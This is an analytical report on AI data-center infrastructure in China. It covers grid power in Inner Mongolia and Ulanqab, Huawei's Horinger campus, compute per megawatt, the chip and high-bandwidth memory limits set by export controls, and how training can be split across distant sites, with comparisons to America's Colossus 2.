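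The one-way routes are often **ultra-high-voltage** lines, which use alternating current at 1,000 kV or direct current at 800 kV or more. A 1,000 kV alternating-current line with a surge impedance of 250 ohms has a natural loading of 4,000 MW, nearly twice that of the strongest American lines. Many of the longest routes use direct current, which needs a huge converter station wherever power enters or leaves the line, so a campus halfway along such a line would need one to connect.

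Most Chinese data centers are still in and around the big eastern cities. Hove says power is hard to get there too, and that local governments have restricted new data centers. Wood Mackenzie analysts Flowers and Thompson, in *Powering China's data centres*, expect data centers in Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang alone to use 148 TWh in 2030, an average of 17 GW. They call the area China's equivalent of PJM.

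An annual electricity surplus also doesn't prevent the sudden trips and power swings that a large campus can cause on any grid. Wang Zesen, an engineer at a State Grid research institute, says in Global Neighbours' *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that the core issue for the grid is instantaneous power rather than the amount of energy used over time.

### How a Chinese site gets its power

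Two state companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, own the power lines in most of China, and other state companies own most of the power plants. A developer usually signs an agreement with a city government, which offers land in an industrial zone where the grid company has built or will build substations. Large projects must also pass a government review of their energy use.

The central government decides which regions to favor. In February 2022 it launched **East Data, West Computing**, a program to build eight computing hubs with ten clusters of data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as the successor to three large projects that move water, gas and electricity across the country. Moving data is much cheaper because a fiber cable costs far less than a power line of the same length. The western hubs, such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou,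 are meant for work that can tolerate some delay, while three hubs near Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou serve users who need quick responses.

A 2021 plan set a maximum delay of 20 milliseconds for new data centers. Light travels about 200 km through fiber in a millisecond, so a signal could make a round trip to a site 2,000 km away within the limit if the cable ran straight and the equipment added no delay. Much of western China is within that distance of the eastern cities.

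China's previous energy plan classed data centers as infrastructure, but the plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a source of electricity demand to be planned alongside clean power, according to *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026). Ma, who directs the research center Carnegie China, thinks Beijing wants data centers to use surplus wind and solar power. The largest data center clusters are in the regions with the highest rates of **curtailment**, which means grid operators turning away power they can't use.

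**Direct supply.** The new plan also promotes "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies one customer through a private line. The customer avoids the grid's delivery charge and various government fees. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) puts the price in western Inner Mongolia at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour from the grid and as little as 0.28 yuan under a direct contract. A campus that used 7 TWh a year would save up to 490 million yuan a year, or about $73 million. The saving is small for a project that costs tens of billions of dollars, so the arrangement is more valuable if it also gets the campus power sooner.

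Existing projects are well below a gigawatt. The company Centrin Data built one of the first in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with 300 MW of wind and solar capacity, 45 MW of storage and a 16 km private line (Zhang 2026, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*). In May 2026, the state power company Datang began supplying a data center in Ningxia from a 500 MW wind and solar project.

Centrin expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours a year from its project, an average of 97 MW, or about a third of the project's capacity. At that rate, a campus drawing 800 MW on average would need nearly 2,500 MW of wind turbines and solar panels to match its annual energy use. It would still need another source on calm nights, when Centrin uses the public grid.

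### Are Chinese sites faster to build?

Equipment delivery and power plant construction are much faster in China. The first two rows of the table are Wood Mackenzie's estimates from mid-2025, and the third comes from Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The last three rows compare Abilene with a campus in Ulanqab owned by the data center company VNET, using dates from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

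| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of a transformer | 48 weeks | 143 weeks |
| Development of an onshore wind farm | 2 years | 5 years |
| Construction of a typical data center | 6–12 months | 12–24 months |
| Land clearing to first building in operation | 15 months (VNET) | 16 months (Abilene) |
| Land clearing to just over 200 MW of IT power | 20 months (VNET) | 18 months (Abilene) |
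| Land clearing to the present plan's full size | About 3.5 years for 700 MW (VNET, projected) | 2.4 years for 824 MW (Abilene) |

Abilene and VNET's campus grew at almost the same pace until December 2025, although industry estimates suggest that China builds twice as fast. Abilene then quadrupled in size within a year, while VNET's campus stayed at 221 MW. Epoch AI expects the western buildings there to take about two years each, and the eastern ones about one.

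One pair of sites can't settle the question. Epoch AI estimated VNET's dates by adding three months to when each building looked complete from above, so they could be off by some months. VNET told Xinhua (*Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, 2026) that the first phase of its Ulanqab cluster had been running since October 2024, nine months before Epoch's date for the first building, though VNET may have meant a different building. VNET may also be in less of a hurry than Oracle, since a finished hall earns little until a customer has chips to put in it.

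VNET's campus also gives a rough upper limit on how long a Chinese grid connection takes. VNET announced its agreement with the city government in March 2024, and four buildings were operating by December 2025. Unless VNET had applied for power before the announcement, it waited no more than 20 months for about 265 MW of facility load (221 MW at a PUE of 1.2). That is much shorter than the usual American wait for a gigawatt, but a site a quarter of that size is easier to connect, and Colossus 2 took only about a month longer.

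Factory-built data centers could be faster still. Caixin Global reports that a modular one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. That figure probably covers a single data center on a prepared site, since the telecom company China Unicom expects each phase of comparable projects to take at least six months, according to Epoch AI.

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab is a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km northwest of Beijing. By the end of June 2026, 68 companies had signed agreements there for 89 data center projects totaling more than 10 GW of IT power, according to Huxiu. By October the city's main development zone had 109 projects, with a planned investment of more than 700 billion yuan (about $104 billion).

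Its average temperature is 4.3°C, and VNET can cool servers there with outdoor air for nearly ten months of the year. Electricity costs only 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Two fiber routes reach Beijing with a delay of about 4.2 milliseconds, close to the 3.5 milliseconds light would need for a round trip through 350 km of straight fiber.

The short delay helps when answering users in Beijing but hardly benefits a training run. Huxiu argues that Ulanqab's closeness to the capital matters more for maintenance, because engineers can take a train from Beijing, fix a problem with the cooling or power, and go home the same day.

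Huawei agreed to build a data center in Ulanqab in 2013, but for the next decade the city mostly stored data and backups. The cold, the low prices and the location don't explain why the boom came so late. Huxiu attributes the timing to who owns the grid. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company, which belongs to the regional government and serves more than 14 million people. When a data center buys power directly from a wind farm, the grid company loses revenue. In most provinces that loss would fall on State Grid, which answers to Beijing. In Ulanqab, the government that wants the data center also owns the grid company, so it can settle the conflict itself.

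State Grid runs the network in eastern Inner Mongolia, which has similar wind, sun and winters to the west. The eastern city of Chifeng is also slightly closer to Beijing than Ulanqab is. Yet three western cities got 37 of the 42 AI computing projects that Inner Mongolia added in the first half of 2026, and about 99% of the investment. This fits Huxiu's argument, but grid ownership is probably one of several reasons, because the west also had a designated national cluster, and older data centers and suppliers that could attract new ones.

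Ulanqab's data centers used 4.3 TWh in 2025, and Xinhua expects them to use 9 TWh in 2026. The 2026 figure would average about 1 GW across the whole city, roughly what Colossus 2 would use at 60% of its capacity. Ulanqab is still one of the largest concentrations of data centers in China. Guizhou's Gui'an hub used 3.4 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, according to CCTV News' *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026). That is an average of less than half a gigawatt.

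Some of the announced campuses are far larger than any now operating. The green energy company Envision opened one in August with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), but it can't be running near that size yet. The city's data centers used about 4 TWh in the first half of the year, so Xinhua's forecast implies about 5 TWh in the second half. That would raise their combined average draw by only 0.2 GW. GDS, another data center company, signed an agreement in June to build a gigawatt campus over five years.

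Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, reported that the AI company DeepSeek plans to add about 1 GW in Ulanqab, partly in its own buildings and partly in rented ones. The gigawatt could therefore be spread over several sites. The first part should open between the end of 2027 and early 2028. DeepSeek has not announced the project, and the cost and chip suppliers are unknown, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. Some independent evidence suggests that the company is expanding there. In April 2026 it advertised for a data center delivery manager and an operations engineer in Ulanqab, and the city's data bureau lists it among the companies with training projects.

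Ulanqab could probably supply one such campus, but perhaps not all the data center capacity that companies have signed up for. The city is planning an industrial park whose data centers would share about 10 GW of nearby wind and solar power. City officials expect the wind and solar to generate more than 30 TWh a year, or about 3.4 GW on average. If all 10 GW of the signed IT capacity ran at 70% load with a PUE of 1.2, it would draw 8.4 GW. More than half of that would have to come from elsewhere on the grid.

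### China's own limits

New mega-scale data centers in China must have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of no more than 1.25, or 1.2 in the national hubs, according to Industry Asia Pacific's *Rystad Energy Forecasts Massive Growth for China Data Center Capacity*. Ulanqab's climate makes the limit fairly easy to meet. A site in the hot south might need evaporative cooling to comply.

New projects in the hubs must also get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. A campus that draws 800 MW on average would need about 2,000 MW of wind and solar to meet that requirement, at Centrin's rate of output. China adds that much every two days, but the developer needs it in the right region. Eco-Business' *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reported in 2025 that trading green power between provinces was still very difficult.

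Provinces must meet central government targets for energy use or carbon emissions, and a gigawatt data center could take up much of a small province's spare allowance. Since 2022, additional renewable power has not counted toward the limits on total energy use, which gives developers another reason to move west.

Wind and solar made up 47% of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of its electricity that year. Their output varies with the weather, and coal plants cover most of the shortfall. A campus could meet the 80% rule over a year and still run mainly on coal power during a calm week in January, so its size depends as much on the strength of the public grid as on the number of wind turbines nearby.

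Water looks like less of a problem than Ulanqab's dry climate suggests. Data centers there are not allowed to cool their equipment with groundwater. In 2025 the city's data companies used 1.54 million cubic meters of water, or 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour, a fifth of the industry average for evaporative cooling. The city produces about 72 million cubic meters of recycled wastewater a year. At 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour, that would be enough for data centers drawing 23 GW, more than twice the IT power that companies have signed up for.

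Many local governments built data centers to attract investment, with little idea of who would use them. The Strategist reports that some western sites use only 20 to 30% of their capacity, against a national target of 60%. Remote sites lacked fast network connections, skilled staff and local customers. President Xi Jinping has criticized officials for all pursuing the same industries, and the central government now says cities using less than half of their data center capacity should not build large new ones.

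National figures also suggest low use. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, from Rystad Energy, puts data centers at 1.2% of China's electricity demand in 2025, an average of about 14 GW. Rystad counts 32 GW of capacity, so sites used less than half their capacity on average, a smaller share than AI data centers typically use. Much of the idle space was built for storage and ordinary computing, so it would need new power and cooling equipment before it could hold dense AI racks.

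### Is power China's decisive advantage?

Some American AI leaders think China finds it easier. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead while an "electron gap" with China persists. Musk predicts that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because it generates more electricity and is adding capacity faster. China plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030. The International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies.

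China also has plenty of room for more data centers. They use a little over 1% of its electricity, compared with about 4% in the United States. Forecasts for 2030 vary widely, but even the highest cited here, 774 TWh from Wood Mackenzie, works out to an average of only 88 GW, less than a quarter of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects.

The counterargument is that American companies can pay to get around the shortage. Electricity for a campus that uses 7 TWh a year would cost about $300 million a year more at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour than at Ulanqab's prices. That is around 1% of the capital cost of a gigawatt campus, and a few weeks of delay would cost more. Even an off-grid gas plant adds only about 13% to the cost of a campus. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese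 firms.

Money can secure power more easily for one campus than for a whole country, however, because the companies are competing for the same turbines. Al Jazeera reported Wood Mackenzie's finding that grid limits halved the number of new American data center projects from one quarter to the next at the end of 2025.

The two arguments imply different site sizes. If power supply is the main limit, American campuses should level off at one or two gigawatts or spread across several regions, while campuses of several gigawatts appear in places like Ulanqab. If American companies can keep overcoming the power shortage by spending more, the largest sites should stay in the United States, and Chinese sites should grow only as fast as their owners can get chips and money.

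So far the evidence favors the second prediction. The only two campuses known to have more than a gigawatt of IT power are American, and one of them relied on gas turbines until this month. China's power advantage would matter more if its companies could buy enough chips to fill their planned sites. DeepSeek's project could be an early test. If the company has the chips by 2028 and the full gigawatt is running within a year or so, power will have held it back much less than it has most American developers.

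## Why are China's largest AI sites smaller than America's?

China's largest AI sites are smaller mainly because Chinese companies can't get enough advanced chips to fill bigger ones. The chips they can get also deliver less compute per watt, so a Chinese site needs more electricity for the same work. VNET's campus in Ulanqab has the most compute of any known Chinese site, at 123,000 H100e, which is a twelfth of Colossus 2's total. An American site first passed that level about two years ago. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February.

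### Huawei's Horinger campus

The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's Horinger campus in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Cottier and Bye studied the campus for Epoch AI using satellite images. Land clearing began in three zones in October 2023, and Huawei has since put up nearly identical three-story buildings there. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling equipment for 286 MW of computers.

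The analysts judged which of the four buildings were running by looking for signs of working cooling towers. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a tower. In another, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move between the satellite's recordings of each color. Based on these signs, three buildings were running by August 2026. The local government announced in September that the fourth had completed its acceptance filing, and Epoch assumes installing the servers will take three more months.

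The images don't show what is in the racks, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the Ascend models Huawei was selling four months before it opened. That gives about 105,000 of the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C equals about 0.76 H100e, and the whole campus comes to 81,000 H100e (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

The study's headline puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's compute, which was correct under Epoch's earlier estimate of 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2. With the late November figure of 1,475,000 H100e, Horinger's share falls to 5.5%. Even the top of the confidence interval is below 10%.

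Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has this timeline for the campus:

| Date | AI buildings running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The final figure of 351 MW differs from the study's 286 MW because it accounts for empty racks and includes a fifth building. The 286 MW is what the cooling equipment on the first four buildings could support if every rack were full. Racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly only about 76% occupied, so Epoch scales the 286 MW down to about 217 MW. It then adds 135 MW for a fifth AI building, which is under construction.

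That building adds little compute for its power, about 275 H100e per megawatt compared with 480 at the campus today. Epoch expects it to use a new chip, the Ascend 950DT, which does 8-bit arithmetic at half the H100's rate. Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in the 950 series than in the 910C, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. The H100e figure somewhat understates the 950DT's capability, because the chip can do 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, which helps when answering users.

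Space and planning permission don't seem to be limiting Horinger's size. According to one report, an unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to 50 buildings. If they all had as much cooling as the first four AI buildings, the campus could support about 3.6 GW of computers.

### How much compute does a megawatt support?

The table compares three Chinese sites with Colossus 2. The chips are Epoch's best guesses.

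| Site | Chip owner | Main chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | ByteDance (speculative) | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Nvidia GB200, GB300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

VNET's site and Horinger use mostly the same chip, so their ratios probably differ because of Epoch's estimates, not the equipment.

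Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has almost the same IT power as Horinger but only 40% of its compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* concludes that the site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with US export rules. The H20 is based on the H200, which is more than six times as fast at arithmetic. Zhangbei may therefore hold around 200,000 chips with the combined computing power of 32,000 H100s. But the H20 still has fast memory, so it is better at answering users than its H100e figure suggests. The latest image is from December 2025, and Alibaba may have replaced some of the chips since then.

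Two other large Chinese sites are Huawei's in Wuhu, with 53,000 H100e on 197 MW, and Envision's in Ulanqab, with 48,000 on 118 MW, according to Epoch AI. Together, the five Chinese sites have 875 MW of IT power and 337,000 H100e. That is 70% of Colossus 2's power but less than a quarter of its compute.

Colossus 2 has 18.2 times as much compute as Horinger. This is the product of two smaller gaps:

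- Power on site: 1,246 MW ÷ 170 MW ≈ 7.3
- Compute per watt: 1,184 ÷ 476 ≈ 2.5

With Colossus 2's chips and its present power, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100e, still less than a seventh of Colossus 2's total, so better chips alone would leave most of the gap. Epoch counts only the power that installed chips can use, so a company that can't get more chips has a small site by this measure even if more electricity is available. Horinger's lower power therefore doesn't show that Inner Mongolia is short of electricity.

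### What limits the number of chips?

Chinese companies can buy foreign chips where the rules allow or use domestic ones. In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. It also stopped foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, so Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. According to Epoch AI, its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, will fit about 224 million in the same area for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at this level of technology work,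 compared with 90% at TSMC.

Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts to get around these problems. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that TSMC had supplied it with 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. That was enough to make 800,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 1.05 million of its 910C chips.

The tightest limit now is **high-bandwidth memory (HBM)**. HBM is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of HBM to China. Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, but Epoch expects this supply to run out in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in quantity.

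Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 production from the memory it can get:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Half of Huawei's chips are the 950PR, which suits only the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed.

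Huawei's production may not grow much once the stockpile is gone. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects Huawei to make about a million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling could raise that to about 11 million, but Huawei would have to smuggle ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion. Epoch considers that much smuggling implausible.

Huawei's chips should improve faster than their supply grows. In September 2025, Huawei published a roadmap for three generations, the Ascend 950, 960 and 970. A year later it presented a faster version of the roadmap, which aims for a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Part of that gain comes from redesigning the chips for low-precision arithmetic, so the gain measured in H100e may be smaller. Epoch expects the 970, due in late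 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to approach the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

### The rules in late 2026

The US government has loosened some export controls and tightened others. In December 2025, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls had since pressed staff to approve these sales faster.

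Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries, a gap that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a license to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule also requires licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

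Reports differ on when the rule takes effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives 90 days after the announcement, which would be mid-February 2027. Both could be right if some parts of the rule take effect later than others.

Nvidia had already begun to limit these rentals itself. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas partners face a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

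China's own policy also favors domestic chips. The government has drafted a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers that would cost about $295 billion and use 80% Chinese technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). At Epoch's standard cost per gigawatt, that would pay for nearly 8 GW of IT power. Tencent and Alibaba plan to switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips in 2027, according to *Alibaba hingga ByteDance Pindah ke Chip Lokal Usai Pembatasan AS* (CNN Indonesia, 2026).

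Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that Beijing wants to do without American chips. Soon after the H200 decision, he wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that its refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. The draft plan and the companies' announcements make that less convincing now. If Beijing enforces the 80% share, the sites in its network will depend on Huawei and its domestic rivals even if Washington allows more exports.

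### What would it take to match Colossus 2?

The table shows how many chips and how much IT power a Chinese company would need for a site to match Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100e. The power figures are based on the H100e per megawatt at Horinger today for the 910C, at Horinger's next building for the 950DT, and at Colossus 1 (810) for the H200.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
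| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 (Colossus 2) | 2.5 | 590,000 | 1.2 GW |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1.5 million | 1.8 GW |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 1.9 million | 3.1 GW |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 2.9 million | 5.4 GW |

A site with 3.1 GW of computers would need about 3.7 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. No campus has that much, but China builds enough power plants and transmission lines that it could probably supply such a site within a few years.

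The chips would be much harder to find. Colossus 2's compute equals 20 months of Huawei's entire production at the 2026 rate. If the site were meant for training, the owner would probably want only chips with HBM. Huawei is making about 750,000 of those in 2026, equal to roughly 490,000 H100e, so the site would take all of that production for three years. The 907,000 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would together provide less than half of Colossus 2's compute.

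Even this comparison makes the Ascend chips look better than they are, because H100e doesn't account for software. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers couldn't get a training run to finish.

Importing Nvidia's H200 chips could let China build larger AI sites. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026 and four Chinese companies share them equally. Each company would get 750,000, enough for a site with half of Colossus 2's present compute. That site would need around 900 MW of IT power, so it would be the first real test of whether China's grid can supply a campus of nearly a gigawatt.

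### Are there other explanations?

Epoch could have missed a large site in China, since its coverage is thinner outside the United States, but a hidden site the size of Colossus 2 would have needed nearly three-quarters of the country's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, which implies a total of around 2 million H100e. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch may well have missed some sites of 100 or 200 MW, but it has searched China's main data center hubs, and a site seven times the size of Horinger would be hard to overlook.

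Chinese companies probably have more compute than their domestic sites suggest, because they also rent chips abroad. Nobody outside the industry knows how much more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud providers don't publish the figure and may not track it. Renting supports the explanation that limited access to chips keeps China's sites smaller. Electricity is cheap in western China, so a company would have less reason to run its models in another country if it could install the same chips at home.

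Another possibility is that China prefers many medium-sized sites. By mid-2024, it had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers across all its regions, according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Many local governments wanted one, and dozens of AI developers compete for the same chips, which must have left fewer chips for each site.

The largest Chinese sites already hold a bigger share of the available chips than the largest American site. VNET's campus has the equivalent of about 162,000 Huawei 910C chips, or 18% of all that Huawei had sold by March 2026, and Horinger has 11%. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has compute equal to about 6% of what Nvidia will make in 2026 alone.

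Chinese companies also plan much larger sites. VNET's Ulanqab campus is part of a project to build three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. Huawei has designed the Atlas 950 SuperCluster to join 64 groups of 8,192 chips. Tom's Hardware puts the cluster's floor area at around 64,000 square meters. Its 524,000 chips would need roughly 940 MW of IT power, judging by the plans for Horinger's next building. But a full gigawatt campus of Huawei's newest chips would have only about a fifth of Colossus 2's compute.

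Lower spending is the most serious alternative explanation. American cloud companies already far outspend their Chinese competitors, and McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio will reach nine to one by 2027. He argues that the Chinese companies spend little because they can't get chips. But they also have less income to spend. Epoch estimates that the combined AI revenue of the six biggest Chinese AI firms is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

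Matching an American site with Chinese chips would also cost more. Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, which does five times as much 8-bit arithmetic, about $40,000. The 2.9 million 950DTs in the table above would cost about $58 billion, compared with $24 billion for the same compute from Nvidia. Cost would therefore be a problem for the largest sites even if Huawei could make as many chips as its customers wanted.

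For now, though, customers want more chips than Huawei can make. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. If money were the tighter limit, Huawei would have spare chips to export, and black-market prices for Nvidia chips would be falling.

### How would we know if the limit had changed?

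The best evidence that chips no longer limit Chinese sites would be a surplus of chips. For example, Huawei might start exporting them in large numbers, or Chinese companies might stop paying high prices for smuggled and rented Nvidia hardware. Power would have become the limit if owners had buildings full of chips but were still waiting for a substation, or if developers in Inner Mongolia started ordering gas turbines to avoid that wait.

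VNET's expansion will be an early test of whether chip supply still limits China's largest sites, which will be the case if the buildings open on time but stay partly empty. Epoch AI projects that the campus will grow from 221 to 700 MW by September 2027 and reach 388,000 H100e. If VNET keeps using the 910C, it will need about 350,000 more of them, which is most of what Huawei can make in 2026 before its stock of Samsung memory runs out. With the 950DT, the same 700 MW would hold only about 255,000 H100e.

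DeepSeek's planned gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia will be a bigger test. TechNode (2026) reported that the company wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips there to answer users' queries, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. That minimum is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Those 160,000 chips would need less than 300 MW of IT power and provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. DeepSeek would need three times that many additional chips to fill the gigawatt.

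Power could also become a limit because Chinese chips use so much of it per unit of compute. Epoch's projection for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028 works out to about 4.5 million H100e. If a Chinese site used as much power per H100e as Horinger's next building, it would need over 16 GW of IT power to match that, more than companies have signed up for in all of Ulanqab. The Ascend 960 and 970 should reduce this figure, but if Huawei's production grows much faster than its chips' efficiency, even China could struggle to power the largest sites.

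## Can several sites do the work of one?

Several linked sites can do most of what a single large one can. Serving users and generating data need only ordinary connections. Training one model across distant sites needs either very fast fiber links or a method that exchanges data less often. Both approaches have worked between distant parts of the United States, but the tests with published results used only a few thousand chips, compared with the hundreds of thousands in a gigawatt campus.

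### What has to travel between the chips?

After each batch of training data, the chips must combine their results, which causes the power swings described earlier. The combined result is a **gradient**, which gives the best small change to each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned). Updating the parameters completes one step, and a training run can take a million steps or more.

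No single chip can hold a large model, so engineers divide the work in several ways. **Tensor parallelism** splits individual multiplications among chips, which combine their results many times within each step. **Pipeline parallelism** gives different layers of the model to different groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the next. **Data parallelism** gives each group a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups combine only their gradients, once per step, so data parallelism is usually the best way to divide work between distant sites.

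Large campuses already work this way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster too big for one building. All the chips that share one copy of the model are in the same building, so only data exchanged between copies travels between buildings. The links between buildings can carry only about a third of the traffic that the chips could send at full speed.

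### Two sites 1,000 km apart

Suppose two 1 GW campuses 1,000 km apart train a model with a trillion parameters, and each handles half of every batch. The gradient has one number per parameter. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, that makes 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. With a link of 100 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction, the exchange takes:

- **Transfer:** 16 ÷ 100 = 0.16 seconds
- **Delay:** 1,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.005 seconds
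- **Total:** 0.165 seconds

Real links have longer delays than the ideal. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart, compared with 10 milliseconds for light in a straight fiber. Transferring the data still takes up most of the total time, so more bandwidth would help more than a shorter link.

The cost of the exchange depends on how long a step takes. Each campus has about 980,000 H100e, and training needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the chips achieve 30% of their peak rate, the two campuses together process:

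2 × 980,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 ÷ (6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 194 million tokens a second

Larger batches make steps longer, but beyond a certain size they barely improve the gradient. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI expects this critical size to grow with the square root of the amount of training data. For a 100-day run on these two campuses, the critical size would be about a billion tokens, so a step would take about 5 seconds. The exchange would therefore add about 3%, or three days, to the run. Software can avoid part of this delay by sending the gradients for some layers while the chips are still working on others.

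With smaller batches, distance would slow training more. DeepSeek's V3 model used at most 63 million tokens per batch. At that size, the two campuses would finish a step in a third of a second without the exchange, which would lengthen each step by half.

The link is cheap. Standard equipment can send 51.2 Tbps through one pair of fibers, so two pairs would be enough. Burying 1,000 km of cable at Epoch's figure of $53,000 per kilometer would cost $53 million, less than 0.1% of the cost of the two campuses.

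NVIDIA has tested this kind of synchronized training on a 340-billion-parameter model. With 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and the same number in Ashburn, training ran at over 96% of the speed it reached with all 3,072 in Chicago. NVIDIA reported only the speed, but the model's quality should be the same, because the chips do the same calculations wherever they are.

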